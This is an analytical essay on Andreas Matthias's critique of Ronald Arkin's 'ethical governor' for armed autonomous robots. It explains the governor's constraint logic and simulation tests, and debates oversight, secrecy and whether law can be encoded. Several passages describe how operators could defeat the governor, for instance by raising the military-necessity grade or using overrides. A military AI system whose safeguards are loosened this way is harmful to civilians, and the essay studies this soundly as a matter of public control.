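# Andreas Matthias's critique of Ronald Arkin's ethical governor for war robots

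## How Arkin's ethical governor decides whether a robot may fire

The ethical governor is a software component for armed autonomous robots. It checks each lethal action before the robot takes it and blocks any that would break the laws of war or the robot's orders. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed it between 2007 and 2009 with funding from the US Army Research Office. In *Algorithmic moral control of war robots* (2011), the philosopher Andreas Matthias concluded that the concept is misleading and dangerous, and that attempts to handle robot morality by algorithm fail to address the moral problems they are meant to solve.

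Matthias worked as a software developer at the University of Kassel for over a decade before he taught philosophy at Lingnan University in Hong Kong, as Reisener and Lehr (2012) note in their German interview with him, *Wir müssten schon über ein alternatives Universum reden*. He coined the term "responsibility gap" for cases in which a learning machine does harm that nobody could have foreseen and for which no human can fairly be blamed.

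Arkin argues for the governor by comparing robots with human soldiers. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, he writes that he doesn't expect a robot to behave perfectly in battle, but he is convinced that robots can behave more ethically than soldiers do. A robot has no need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure of a target, and its decisions aren't affected by fear or anger. His evidence about human soldiers includes a US Army survey of their conduct in Iraq. Arkin thinks an imperfect robot would be worth building if it killed fewer civilians than the soldiers it replaced.

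### The legal terms

The laws of war are international laws, such as the Geneva Conventions, on how the parties to an armed conflict may conduct it. Rules of engagement are a military authority's orders on when and how its forces may use force in a given operation. Arkin, Wagner and colleagues explain in *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems* that in the United States, military lawyers help write these rules, which must comply fully with the laws of war. On paper, rules of engagement can therefore narrow what the law allows a soldier to do but cannot widen it. Just war theory is a much older philosophical tradition, dating back to Augustine, on when going to war is justified and how a war may be fought.

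Military necessity is the military advantage that an attack must serve. According to *Military necessity*, a glossary entry from the International Committee of the Red Cross, it generally runs against humanitarian demands, and humanitarian law aims to balance the two. Proportionality is part of that balance. It requires that the expected harm to civilians not be excessive for the military gain, even when the target is lawful. Arkin and colleagues describe proportionality a little differently, as using no more force than the objective requires. An attack can meet their requirement and still fail the first one, since one small bomb may be the least force that will achieve the objective and still kill too many bystanders for the military gain. The governor's prototype includes some of both, because it searches for the least damaging way to attack and also caps the damage allowed.

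Arkin also borrows the principle of double intention from the political philosopher Michael Walzer. The traditional doctrine of double effect excuses civilian deaths that an attacker foresees but does not intend, provided they are proportionate. Walzer's version also requires the attacker to try to reduce those deaths and to accept some risk or loss in doing so.

### From the steam engine to the gun

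The ethical governor is named after James Watt's governor for the steam engine, which holds the engine at a set speed. Two weighted balls hang on arms that spin with the engine. When the engine runs too fast, the balls swing outwards and a linkage narrows the steam valve; when it slows, they sink and the valve opens again. Arkin, Ulam and Duncan (2009), in *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, borrowed the idea of keeping a machine within predefined bounds, but made the bounds ethical instead of mechanical. The likeness is loose, because Watt's governor adjusts a valve by degrees, while theirs mainly permits or blocks a lethal action, much as a safety catch does. Their governor can also change which weapon the robot uses and where it releases it.

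The ethical governor sits between the robot's behavioural controller, which proposes actions, and the actuators, which carry them out. Arkin and his co-authors describe it as a "bolt-on" component and as a deliberate bottleneck that forces a second opinion before the robot uses lethal force. In their notation, ρ is the proposed response and P-unethical is the set of all unethical lethal responses. No ρ in this set may reach the actuators. If the controller proposes one, the governor replaces it with the null response, and the robot continues its mission without firing.

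### From perception to permission

Whenever the controller proposes a lethal action, a module called the evidence generator first turns sensor readings, target information and mission data into logical statements, such as that the target is within the kill zone (the area in which orders allow attacks) or close to a medical facility. It posts these statements on a shared "blackboard" and recomputes them on every cycle. The design also requires the robot's perceptual system to give each possible target a class, such as combatant or noncombatant, and a degree of certainty. If the certainty is below a threshold fixed before the mission, the robot may not attack the target, though it could manoeuvre to get a better look.

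The governor then fetches its constraints. A constraint is a stored rule that either forbids a lethal action or requires one, and each has these data fields:

- its type, prohibition or obligation
- its origin, in the laws of war or the rules of engagement
- a flag that marks it as active or inactive for the current mission
- a short description and a full one, for human readers
- a classification, which helps to sort the constraints
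- its logical form, the only part that expresses the rule's content for the machine

The legal rule protecting cultural property loses much of its detail when put into logical form. Its full description covers buildings dedicated to religion, art and science, among others, but its logical form is "TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark", meaning that the robot has identified the target and the target is near a landmark. The system stores constraints from the laws of war in long-term memory, where changing them requires a special two-key permission, and constraints from a mission's rules of engagement in short-term memory. A constraint's active flag can also record an operator's override.

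Before any of these rules come into play, three conditions must hold: the robot has authority to use lethal force, military necessity exists, and someone has assumed responsibility. The robot must also have identified its target with enough certainty. The governor checks the prohibitions first, and every one of them must come out false. It then checks the obligations, of which at least one must come out true. Finally it looks for a proportionate way to attack. Put as a formula, the robot may fire only if

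A ∧ D ∧ ¬(F₁ ∨ … ∨ Fₙ) ∧ (O₁ ∨ … ∨ Oₘ) ∧ Q

where A stands for the three preconditions, D for sufficient identification of the target, each F for a prohibition, each O for an obligation and Q for proportionality.

A single prohibition that applies therefore blocks an attack, however many obligations support it. The formula also excludes attacks that the rules permit but do not require. The robot fires only when its orders require it to, so it passes over a lawful target that it has not been ordered to attack. This makes it more restrained than the law requires.

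When the governor blocks an attack, the robot's next step depends on the reason. If an already identified target has since surrendered or been wounded, the governor reclassifies it as a noncombatant and alerts friendly forces to take a prisoner. In any other case where the attack would break a prohibition, the robot reports, replans and continues its mission. Its planning system also receives the constraint that caused the block, so that the robot or its human commander can look for an alternative.

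### Limiting the damage

Once an attack has passed the checks on prohibitions and obligations, a component called the collateral damage estimator searches for a weapon and a release position. It starts with the most effective weapon for the target and considers each position from which that weapon would destroy the target, rejecting any that would violate a prohibition. For each remaining position, it estimates what the report calls "carnage", a tally of structural damage and of casualties among noncombatants, combatants and friendly forces. It then selects the position with the lowest figure. If that figure is too high for the target's importance, or if no lawful position exists, it repeats the search with a less effective weapon. If no weapon is acceptable, the governor blocks the attack.

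How much damage is too much depends on military necessity, which the prototype grades from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Arkin and colleagues set a ceiling for each grade:

| Grade of military necessity | Most collateral damage an attack may cause |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 | Medium |
| 4 | Medium |
| 5 | High |

Grades 3 and 4 have the same effect. At grade 5 there is no cap, and only the prohibitions can prevent an attack with high collateral damage. The decision therefore depends heavily on the grade, which the governor receives as an input and cannot check. The report also gives no number of deaths at which "low" damage becomes "medium".

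The published procedure stops at the first weapon that passes, so it minimises harm across the release positions for that weapon without checking whether a weaker one would do less. Elsewhere the report describes a search over weapons and positions together, so the published procedure may simplify what the software did. The difference would matter because the prototype's weapons vary widely in their chance of success and the area they endanger. Against a convoy of two to four vehicles, the aircraft's chain gun has a 2% chance of success, a Hellfire missile 20% and a GBU-12, a 500-pound bomb, 90%. The gun might kill or injure noncombatants within 1 foot, the missile within 20 feet and the bomb within 2,000 feet.

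### The cemetery and the convoy

Arkin, Ulam and Duncan ran the governor in MissionLab, their laboratory's simulation software, on a simulated unmanned aircraft with four Hellfire missiles and two GBU-12 bombs. The aircraft flies a set route through two kill zones, where it is authorized to attack groups of enemy soldiers, small convoys and tanks. No high-priority targets are known to be in the area, so military necessity is set to 2. To give the governor something to restrain, the researchers set the controller to attack every enemy it identified.

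In the first kill zone, the aircraft finds a group of enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the controller proposes an attack. The blackboard then contains these statements: the target is in the kill zone, the robot has identified it, it is a group of soldiers, and it is close to a cultural landmark. The prototype counts a cemetery as a cultural landmark, so the prohibition on attacks near such places applies, and the governor suppresses the attack before checking the obligations or estimating the damage.

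Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2016), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, say that they based this scenario loosely on a real event. It was probably the one reported in CBS News' 2006 story *U.S. To Probe Leaked Photo Of Taliban*, in which US forces watched a large group of Taliban fighters in southern Afghanistan and decided not to bomb them. The military said that the group was in a cemetery, probably for a funeral. NBC News, which had published the photograph, reported that Army officers wanted to strike with a Predator drone but the rules of engagement prevented it. If this is the right event, people followed the rule without a governor, which frustrated at least one officer. The prototype lists the rule under the laws of war, whereas NBC attributed it to the rules of engagement.

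In the second kill zone, a harder case, the aircraft identifies a convoy of enemy vehicles with a hospital a short distance to the west, a heavily populated apartment building to the north and a stationary taxi to the south. This time no prohibition applies at the first check, although the hospital is close by. The prototype evidently forbids any attack near the cemetery, but near the hospital it forbids only release positions from which the blast would damage the building. The obligation "Enemy convoys must be engaged" does apply, and the prototype begins searching for a weapon and a release position.

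The search rejects positions from which a GBU-12 would damage the hospital, since that would break the laws of war. It also rejects positions from which the bomb would damage the apartment building, because the target isn't important enough to justify the harm. It then finds a position that leaves both buildings standing and keeps expected noncombatant casualties low. The people in the taxi may still die. Arkin and colleagues acknowledge this, saying that no release position would have removed all risk to noncombatants and that the military necessity of the target allowed for limited collateral damage. But in the published procedure, the search ends once the GBU-12 passes. It never compares the bomb with a Hellfire, which might have hit the convoy and spared the taxi, but with a much lower chance of success. Walzer's principle seems to call for that comparison.

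### Assumptions behind the demonstration

In both cases, the simulated aircraft starts with the soldiers and the enemy convoy already correctly identified, which is the hardest part. Arkin and colleagues call accurate target recognition a major assumption of the research. In Georgia Tech's *Military Robots for the 'War After Next'* (2009), Arkin admitted that the technology for telling combatants from noncombatants did not yet exist, though he saw no fundamental barrier to it. In their later account, Arkin and colleagues still consider it beyond the state of the art in most situations, and hope for progress from better sensors, faster processing and data from many vantage points at once. The governor cannot make up for a failure in target recognition. If the perceptual system mistakes a line of buses for an enemy convoy and reports high certainty, every later step can run correctly and the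 robot will still bomb the buses.

The weapon figures and the damage table are hypothetical, as the report states, and the feasibility test took place entirely in simulation. Within those limits the software worked. Given true statements and clear rules, it blocked one attack and changed another. The test did not compare the robot with human soldiers, so Arkin's central thesis remained a hypothesis. Arkin called these first steps very preliminary and thought it too early to tell whether the venture would succeed. *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a more recent paper by Arkin and colleagues with funding from the US defence research agency DARPA, reuses the convoy scenario's hospital, apartment building and taxi to illustrate a method for scoring autonomous weapons over many simulated variants of a mission.

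## Conflicting interests and public control of the robot's rules

Matthias objects to the comparison with a steam engine that gives the governor its name. According to the abstract of *Algorithmic moral control of war robots*, the comparison hides a clash of interests in whoever designs or operates the robot. Watt's governor involved no such clash. In the ethical governor, Matthias concludes, it makes effective control of the robot impossible in the form Arkin proposed. He described the interests more fully the next year in his interview with Reisener and Lehr. Taken together, the two texts support this argument:

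1. The owner of a steam engine wants a steady speed, so a working governor serves the owner's interest.
2. The military that builds and operates an ethical governor wants to win.
3. Morality is a set of rules for deciding impartially, so an honest version of it will sometimes favour the enemy.
4. The military cannot accept that, so it will give its robots a version of morality that favours its own side.
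5. While the military builds and runs the governor, then, the governor cannot effectively control the robot.

### The military's interest in restraint

Steam engines support this argument less well than they seem to. A mill owner had good reason to want Watt's governor working, since an engine that ran too fast could spoil the work or wreck the machine. But steam boilers also had safety valves, which crews on American steamboats sometimes weighted or tied down to get more pressure. In 1852 Congress left that motive in place but gave federal inspectors the power to lock a safety valve away from the crew. The ethical governor resembles the safety valve more than Watt's governor, because the people running the machine may gain by defeating it.

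A military wants to win, but Matthias goes too far when he says in the interview that it has no interest at all in a moral module that really works. A commander whose forces kill civilians unlawfully can face prosecution, lose the support of allies, and find that soldiers who ignore one kind of order begin to ignore others. Each side also hopes the other will spare its captured and wounded soldiers. *Stepping back from the brink* (2021) says the military value of autonomous weapons is hard to give up, but argues for regulating them because of both strategic and ethical risks.

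In Breaking Defense's *Should we ban killer robots* (2019), US civilian and military leaders insist on keeping a "human in the loop", a person who approves each use of force, for ethical and tactical reasons. The article links this to a deep need in military culture to control the chaos of battle. This is good evidence that commanders want robots that obey them, but weaker evidence that they want robots that spare civilians, because a commander may value control just as much when ordering an illegal strike.

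The 2006 incident in Afghanistan that probably inspired Arkin's cemetery test fits Matthias's claim about impartial rules, since the rule against striking the gathering protected enemy fighters. But it does not fit his conclusion well, because the military's own rules reportedly held back officers who wanted to attack. The people who write a military's rules can want more restraint than the people who carry out its missions.

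### What an operator could change

Whether the clash of interests ruins the governor depends on who can change what. The two-key permission that protects the stored laws of war would stop one impatient officer from deleting the rule on cemeteries. It wouldn't stop an institution that had decided to delete the rule, if both keys belonged to people under the same command. Much of what decides an attack also lies outside those stored laws:

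- the rules of engagement for the mission, including any obligation to attack
- the boundaries of the kill zone
- the degree of certainty the robot needs before it may attack a target
- the grade of military necessity
- operator overrides, which can make a constraint inactive

In Arkin's convoy simulation, military necessity was set at 2. If the bomb would have damaged the apartment building from every possible release position, the governor would have tried a weaker weapon or blocked the attack. If the operator had entered 5 instead, the governor could have released the bomb despite that damage, without any change to the stored laws of war.

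Matthias is right that a governor cannot restrain the people who set its inputs if they don't want restraint. But it can still help in a narrower way when a commander wants to keep the rules, by catching an attack that the robot's controller should not have proposed. "Impossible" is therefore too strong a conclusion. The premises show that outsiders have no good reason to rely on the governor while the military alone builds it, sets its inputs and checks it. That is a serious fault in a device meant to make armed robots acceptable, but outside checks could reduce it, as they did with the steamboat valve.

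Matthias applies the same reasoning to Arkin. He points out in the interview that the US Army paid for the research, and he is not surprised that Arkin reports successes and wants to calm the public. The funding is a reason to check Arkin's results, but it cannot show that they are wrong. Arkin was also more cautious than Matthias's account suggests, since he called his results preliminary.

### Secret rules and secret code

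In the 2011 abstract, Matthias warns that experimental "moral" controllers threaten to regulate battlefield ethics ad hoc, away from public scrutiny and democratic control. In the interview, he says that a secret circle of military functionaries writes the rules of engagement. He says they have no democratic mandate, and nobody outside can influence them, or identify them afterwards and hold them to account. Programmers then turn the rules into code. Even if the rules were good, Matthias asks who has read, checked and approved that code. Under all current plans, he says, neither the public nor the enemy, who has an interest in moral treatment, can see it, so only a few developers know what the robot will really do.

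Matthias's description of the rule-writers is exaggerated, at least for a democracy. Military lawyers help write the US rules, and the forces that follow them answer to elected civilians. Some of the rules also become public, such as those for the Kosovo conflict, which Matthias quotes from Arkin's book. But governments often classify such rules during a war, so voters can rarely object in time.

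The point about code is stronger, and Arkin's own design illustrates it. A lawyer might approve the written description of the cultural property rule, but the robot would follow only the rule's logical form, in which a programmer has decided what "near a cultural landmark" means. In a human platoon given the same order, dozens of people might notice a bad reading of it, whereas a mistake in the governor's code would affect every robot that ran the software.

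Software also has the advantage that it can be corrected. When Reisener and Lehr ask how one could punish a machine, Matthias says that reprogramming can reliably stop it from repeating a particular fault, whereas five years in prison may not improve a criminal. An auditor could also read a governor's rules line by line, which nobody can do with a soldier's mind. But such an audit helps only if somebody outside the military has access to the code.

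The natural objection is that publishing a weapon's software would help the enemy. An enemy who knew the governor's certainty threshold could disguise vehicles just well enough to stay below it, and one who knew the limits of the protected area around a cemetery could park tanks inside it. A policy essay from the Hoover Institution, an American think tank, grants that secrecy about autonomous weapons serves real interests. But it urges the United States to resist its habit of secrecy, because the country also has an interest in shaping the norms for these weapons.

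The reply justifies keeping only some of the system secret. The laws of war are already public, and an enemy can shelter beside a hospital without knowing the robot's code. Arkin has also published the logical form of his cultural property rule. The thresholds, distances and sensor software would help an enemy most. A government could publish the constraints and let inspectors from outside the military examine the rest in confidence. International law already obliges many states to review the legality of new weapons, but each state reviews its own and need not publish the result. Confidential outside inspection would go further, though it would fall short of the full openness that Matthias wants.

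### Matthias's conditions

Matthias says in the interview that anyone serious about moral combat robots would have to open the whole program to the public and give it democratic legitimacy and oversight. He says independent third parties would also have to design and build the moral modules, because the military has the wrong interests for the job. Lucy Suchman's chapter in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (2025) discusses a related idea, extending human control from military operations to democratic governance.

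The conditions address Matthias's complaints about secret rule-writers, unread code and a builder with an interest in the conflict. But even if an independent firm built a flawless governor and published all its code, the military would still choose the grade of military necessity for each mission. Outside control would also have to cover those inputs, for instance through a record of every grade and override that investigators could examine afterwards.

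Reisener and Lehr asked whether there would be hope for moral war robots if the world met all these conditions and agreed on how to behave in war. Matthias doubted it, but he granted that it might then be possible to build a machine that acted better in war than a human. He objected that none of the conditions holds in reality. This part of his critique of Arkin is therefore more about institutions than about what software can do.

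A recent dispute, which Matthias did not discuss, bears on whether a military would accept limits from a supplier. The Pentagon labelled the AI company Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and in September 2026 a divided appeals court in Washington upheld the label. The majority found ample support for the view that continued use of the company's Claude models posed a national-security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Pentagon's central argument was that it need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential military operations (Eastman, *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, 2026). In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argues that the decision gives the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and conflicts with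 a federal court's ruling in California on a parallel designation. It also argues that the decision exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, as Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports. Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (20 November 2026) considered it likely that the full court would rehear the case. The Pentagon's position supports Matthias's doubt that a military will let outsiders restrain it. But the Pentagon may object mainly to a private company setting the limits, and a company's terms would not meet Matthias's demand for democratic approval.

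### The human in the loop

Reisener and Lehr asked whether Matthias's concerns also applied to the standard armed drones of 2012, which needed a person's approval before they fired. Matthias called the human in the loop a diversion, meant to persuade the public that the machines are not really autonomous. His example was a robot that detects a muzzle flash and fires back at the spot within a tenth of a second. If a person had to approve the shot, the enemy would already have moved, so the design makes sense only if the robot fires by itself. He added that even when a person is present, the situation gives that person no interest in contradicting the machine.

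The muzzle-flash robot is a good example of a weapon that leaves no time for human approval, but we can't conclude much from it about slower attacks, such as a strike from a drone that has been watching its target. In the Afghan incident, people had time to consult the rules and hold their fire. Operators under pressure may well defer to a machine, but Matthias offers no evidence in the interview that they always do. Arkin agreed with him about the trend. In 2009 he wrote that humans still made the decision to use lethal force, but that machines were taking over more of the targeting. The change has been slower than Matthias's remarks implied. In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), activists say that drones able to strike independently have been used in a few conflict zones, but not widely.

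### Dictatorships, terrorists and a ban

Matthias also thinks the debate focuses too much on the United States. The technology is available worldwide, he says, and dictatorships would use it against their own citizens as well as in foreign wars. Combat robots are small and mobile and can identify a person from a photograph. He expects some to leak out of military stocks, and he worries that a terrorist could then use one to destroy a shopping centre from a distance.

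These objections apply to armed robots in general, and even a perfect governor would do little to address them. Arkin's governor is added to the robot as a separate component, so a regime or a thief could remove it and keep the weapon. The objections count against Arkin's project only if the promise of ethical robots makes governments more willing to build them. Matthias hints at this when he accuses Arkin of wanting to calm the public.

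Matthias proposed an international ban on building and using such robots, like the one on certain landmines, with the United Nations monitoring compliance. The interviewers had mentioned a proposal by Wendell Wallach, of Yale's bioethics centre, for a US presidential order. Matthias doubted that it would help, because the problem is international and a president would want the robots in order to fight wars without human casualties.

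That reasoning also weakens his own proposal, since a president who wants the robots has little reason to sign a treaty against them. The 1997 landmine treaty partly answers this objection, because most states joined it even though the United States, Russia and China did not. A ban on robots would be harder to verify, because an inspector can recognise a landmine by sight, whereas a remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one may differ only in their software. To monitor a ban, the United Nations would need access to the code that, according to Matthias, militaries keep secret. The Hoover Institution essay rejects such treaties as unworkable and ethically questionable, partly because autonomy develops in small steps and partly because the precision of some systems has humanitarian advantages. Matthias accepts that people can disagree about how effective a ban would be, but thinks it more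 promising than a presidential order.

As of December 2026, no such treaty exists. In November, states meeting in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to work on a possible accord for two more years, but did not commit to binding rules. ABC News reported that seven countries had proposed opening negotiations and that activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding instrument. A General Assembly resolution has wide support (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*), but decisions under the convention need consensus, so a single country can block them. Supporters of the landmine ban faced the same obstacle in the 1990s and negotiated their treaty outside the convention.

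## Whether laws, orders and moral rules can be encoded together

Open code and independent inspectors would let outsiders check that a robot follows its rules, but not that the rules are moral ones. In the abstract of *Algorithmic moral control of war robots*, Matthias argues that the ethical governor rests on a fundamental confusion between laws, rules of just war, "terms of engagement" (the rules of engagement) and moral rules. The abstract doesn't list the properties that Arkin is supposed to have confused, but the four kinds of rule differ in ways that matter to anyone programming a robot:

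| Kind of rule | Who makes it | Whom it binds | Is it impartial? | How it changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laws of war | States, through treaties and long practice | All sides in a conflict | Yes, whoever started the war | By new treaties or a slow change in practice |
| Rules of engagement | One side's military authorities | That side's forces in an operation | No | By order, sometimes overnight |
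| Just war theory | Philosophers and theologians, by argument | Nobody legally, though it addresses everyone who starts or fights a war | Yes in aim, though the side with a just cause may be allowed more | By better arguments |
| Moral rules | Disputed: candidates include reason, custom and conscience | Everyone | Yes, on most accounts | People change their minds, but no authority can repeal them |

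Arkin's design separates laws from orders better than the charge suggests. It labels each constraint with its origin and stores the laws of war separately. It has no separate place for moral rules or just war theory, though one of its categories of constraint, double intention, comes from just war theory. The other categories are military necessity, proportionality and discrimination (telling combatants from civilians), which are all legal principles, and a category labelled "other". Walzer proposed double intention as a philosophical principle, though the law contains something similar in the duty to take feasible precautions.

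Arkin wants the governor to stop every unethical attack, but it checks attacks only against its stored laws and orders. It can therefore succeed only if every unethical attack breaks at least one of them.

### Lawful but wrong, ordered but unlawful

Arkin and colleagues themselves mention a case in which a lawful attack may be wrong. They write that a soldier may legally shoot an openly hostile child soldier, but they ask whether another course of action is available. Suppose a twelve-year-old fires a rifle at an armoured robot that could drive away. Shooting back would probably be lawful, but most people would think it wrong, since the robot has no life of its own to protect. No prohibition in the governor would apply, and if the robot's orders required it to engage armed attackers, the governor would let it shoot.

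A programmer could add a prohibition on shooting children, because the governor can hold rules stricter than the law. But the same prohibition would stop the robot from defending a village against child soldiers, and somebody would have to decide in advance whether that was right.

Orders can also break the law. In October 1942 Hitler ordered German forces to kill captured Allied commandos, including men in uniform who had surrendered. A governor whose encoded laws of war had not been altered would block such killings. Arkin's design can therefore stop a robot from carrying out an unlawful order, but not from committing a wrong that both the law and its orders allow.

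The governor also has no input for whether the war itself is just. A robot fighting for an aggressor can obey every law of war, since those laws apply equally to both sides. Among just war theorists, Walzer holds that soldiers on the unjust side do no wrong by fighting if they obey those laws. Jeff McMahan, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that they do wrong, because they kill people who are justly defending themselves.

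### The airliner over Kosovo

Matthias gave Reisener and Lehr an example of orders that seem to contradict each other, quoting two of the rules of engagement for the Kosovo conflict. One protects civilians and civilian objects from attack, and the other makes enemy aircraft flying within enemy territory legitimate targets. Matthias pointed out that the second rule would cover even a civil aircraft controlled by the enemy country's civil aviation authority. An airliner would then be both protected and a legitimate target. He concluded that rules of engagement contradict themselves and for that reason alone cannot serve as binding instructions.

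The governor can cope with this contradiction. Let C mean that the robot has recognised the aircraft as civilian, and E that it is an enemy aircraft in enemy airspace. The first rule becomes a prohibition that applies when C is true. The second rule only permits an attack, and the governor has no category for permissions, so a programmer would have to leave it out or turn it into an obligation to attack whenever E is true. Even with the obligation, the robot may fire only if

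¬C ∧ E

and the governor's other conditions hold. For the airliner, both C and E are true, so the formula is false and the governor blocks the attack. For a fighter jet, C is false and E is true, so the attack goes on to the proportionality check. Together the two rules amount to an instruction to attack enemy aircraft unless they are civilian. Prohibitions on firing can never trap the governor in a contradiction either, because it can obey all of them at once by not firing.

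The outcome then depends on whether the robot recognises the airliner. If it misses the signs and sets C to false, E is enough to permit the attack. In July 1988 the crew of the US cruiser Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The governor's certainty threshold might not prevent such a mistake, because a robot could be quite sure that an aircraft belonged to the enemy country without knowing whether it was civilian. A safer formula would require positive evidence that the aircraft is military. A programmer can't tell from the two rules Matthias quotes which formula to write.

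The ranking of the rules is also a choice. Lawyers commonly settle a conflict between rules by following either the more specific rule or the higher-ranking one, and here the two methods lead to opposite results. The rule about aircraft is more specific than the general rule about civilian objects, so following it makes the airliner a target. Following the higher-ranking rule keeps the airliner safe, because its protection comes from international law as well as from orders.

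The second answer is the right one. Dinstein, in *Legitimate Military Objectives Under The Current*, notes that in 1996 the International Court of Justice called the distinction between combatants and civilians an "intransgressible" principle of customary law. An airliner loses its protection only if it becomes a military objective, for instance by carrying troops. Arkin's algorithm reaches the correct result because Arkin put prohibitions first. So Matthias's example doesn't show that the governor fails, but it shows that orders alone cannot determine what a machine should do. Someone has to define "enemy aircraft" and rank the rules, and every robot running the software will act on those decisions.

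### Arkin's case for using the law

Arkin's work contains two answers to the broader charge of confusion. The first is that rules of engagement must comply fully with the laws of war, so an order to attack airliners would be invalid. This settles which rule should prevail, but it doesn't ensure that people draft orders carefully, and the Kosovo wording suggests that they sometimes haven't.

The second answer is that negotiated law is a usable guide where people disagree about ethics. Arkin and colleagues observe that there are several ethical frameworks, and that which one people think appropriate often depends on their culture and period. Some ethical arguments lead to the conclusion that all war is wrong, so they give a weapon's designer no guidance. States have, however, agreed on legal texts. The first Geneva Convention dates from 1864, and by Arkin and colleagues' count, 196 states have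 ratified the 1949 Conventions, while 174, 169 and 79 have ratified the later protocols.

Matthias starts from much the same disagreement. In the interview he says that no single moral system can describe how people act morally every day, because they rely on Kant's ethics in one situation and Aristotle's in another. He infers that we would not know what we were programming, while Arkin infers that we should program the law instead. Arkin's approach is sensible if the aim is a robot that commits fewer war crimes, but it doesn't justify calling the robot ethical. Wide agreement on the laws of war shows that states can accept them, and states did so partly because they could still fight and win wars under them.

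Law is also hard to turn into code. *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*, a post on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, quotes the conclusion of Arkin's 2007 report on the project. Arkin's list of "daunting problems remaining" begins with converting international protocols and battlefield ethics into a form that machines can use. The legal rule of proportionality, for example, forbids "excessive" civilian harm but supplies no scale, so whoever applies it has to weigh lives against military gain. The prototype's table of five grades does not remove that moral judgement, because somebody already made it when filling in the table.

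### Whether morality fits into rules

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser make a more general argument in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015). They doubt that anyone could write morality down as a list of rules, however long. Applied to a weapon like Arkin's, their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A programmed weapon can follow only rules that it can apply without moral judgement.
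2. No set of rules would let someone without moral judgement act rightly in every situation.
3. The weapon will therefore sometimes do wrong where a person with good judgement would have seen what to do.

Most of the dispute is about the second premise. Its defenders point out that applying a rule takes judgement about whether the rule was meant for the case at hand. A further rule could settle that, but applying it would also take judgement.

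The governor's rule on cultural landmarks blocks an attack on soldiers at a funeral, which seems right. It would also block an attack on gunmen firing from the same cemetery at refugees. The 1954 Hague Convention on cultural property might permit the second attack, since it lets a military waive the protection where military necessity imperatively requires it. The governor's logical form of the rule omits this exception. A programmer could add it, but would then have to define "imperatively", and the next unforeseen case would require another repair.

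One objection is that a governor doesn't have to encode all of morality, as long as it allows only attacks that are clearly acceptable, even if it blocks many other acceptable ones. That might work for a gun that shoots down missiles over an empty sea. In a city, few attacks would be clearly acceptable, and people can also die because the robot holds fire, as the refugees would. The argument from codifiability is therefore much weaker against a robot with a narrow job than against a general replacement for soldiers.

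The first premise also fits Arkin's governor better than it fits many newer systems. Machine learning systems can learn patterns from thousands of human judgements without anyone writing the rules down. A system trained this way might handle exceptions that no programmer foresaw, but it would lack rules that an auditor can read, which are one of the governor's main attractions.

### What a computer cannot decide

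Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics*, look for a limit that comes from computing itself. They use four versions of the trolley problem, in which someone must choose whether to intervene as a runaway trolley heads down a track. In the first, the trolley will hit either playing children or workmen, so there is no fully right choice. In the second, a bystander can stop a villainess from sending the trolley towards the workmen only by shooting her, but doesn't know that she is about to change her mind. In the third, she does pull the lever, but rust has jammed the switch, so the shot is again needless. A human would do no better than a robot in any of these three cases.

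The fourth version is designed to rule out both of these excuses. The villainess, who now seems to have reformed, has written the software for an automatic switch. A robot with her complete source code must decide whether to release her or keep her in custody. It should detain her if any input would make the software send a train towards the workmen, and release her otherwise. One choice is clearly right and the robot has all the facts, but no algorithm can always find the right choice.

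The proof depends on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. Suppose an algorithm A always determined this correctly. We could then build a program A′ that takes the code of any program B and uses A to predict whether B stops when given its own code as input. If A predicts that B stops, A′ runs forever; otherwise, A′ stops. Now suppose A′ is given its own code. If A′ stops, A must have predicted that it would stop, so A′ runs forever. If A′ runs forever, A must have predicted that it would run forever, so A′ stops. Both cases are contradictory, so A cannot exist.

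Englert and colleagues then turn any halting question into a question about the switch. Take a program B with an input y, and write switch software that does the following:

- It receives an input n bits long.
- It runs the first n steps of B on y.
- If B stops within those steps, it sends the train towards the workmen. Otherwise it finishes harmlessly.

This software always finishes, in time roughly proportional to n, but it is dangerous on some input if and only if B eventually stops on y. A robot that could judge all switch software correctly could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The robot could test longer and longer inputs and would eventually catch any guilty programmer, but it might hold an innocent one forever.

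They also give a military version, in which drones inspect the autopilot software of self-driving convoys and must destroy only the convoys whose software is malicious. No algorithm could judge every such case correctly.

The theorem is correct, but it is a weak objection to Arkin's governor. The governor checks short logical formulas against statements on its blackboard, which always finishes, and it never has to predict what an arbitrary program will do. The theorem also concerns the worst case. Englert and colleagues concede that the impossible cases might be rare, and they do not claim that a human could do better.

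Englert and colleagues also suggest a partial remedy. A manufacturer would have to supply a specification, the software, and a proof that the software meets the specification. The proof must be one that a computer can check, which is possible even when no algorithm could have found it. Such proofs would help with Matthias's worry that nobody can guarantee that a robot will follow its programmed rules, but they would not show that the specification states the law correctly or that the law is right. Englert and colleagues would still prefer that nobody developed these weapons, and they fear that a government could misuse their theorem to excuse a robot's crimes as provably unavoidable.

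### Scoring law and ethics separately

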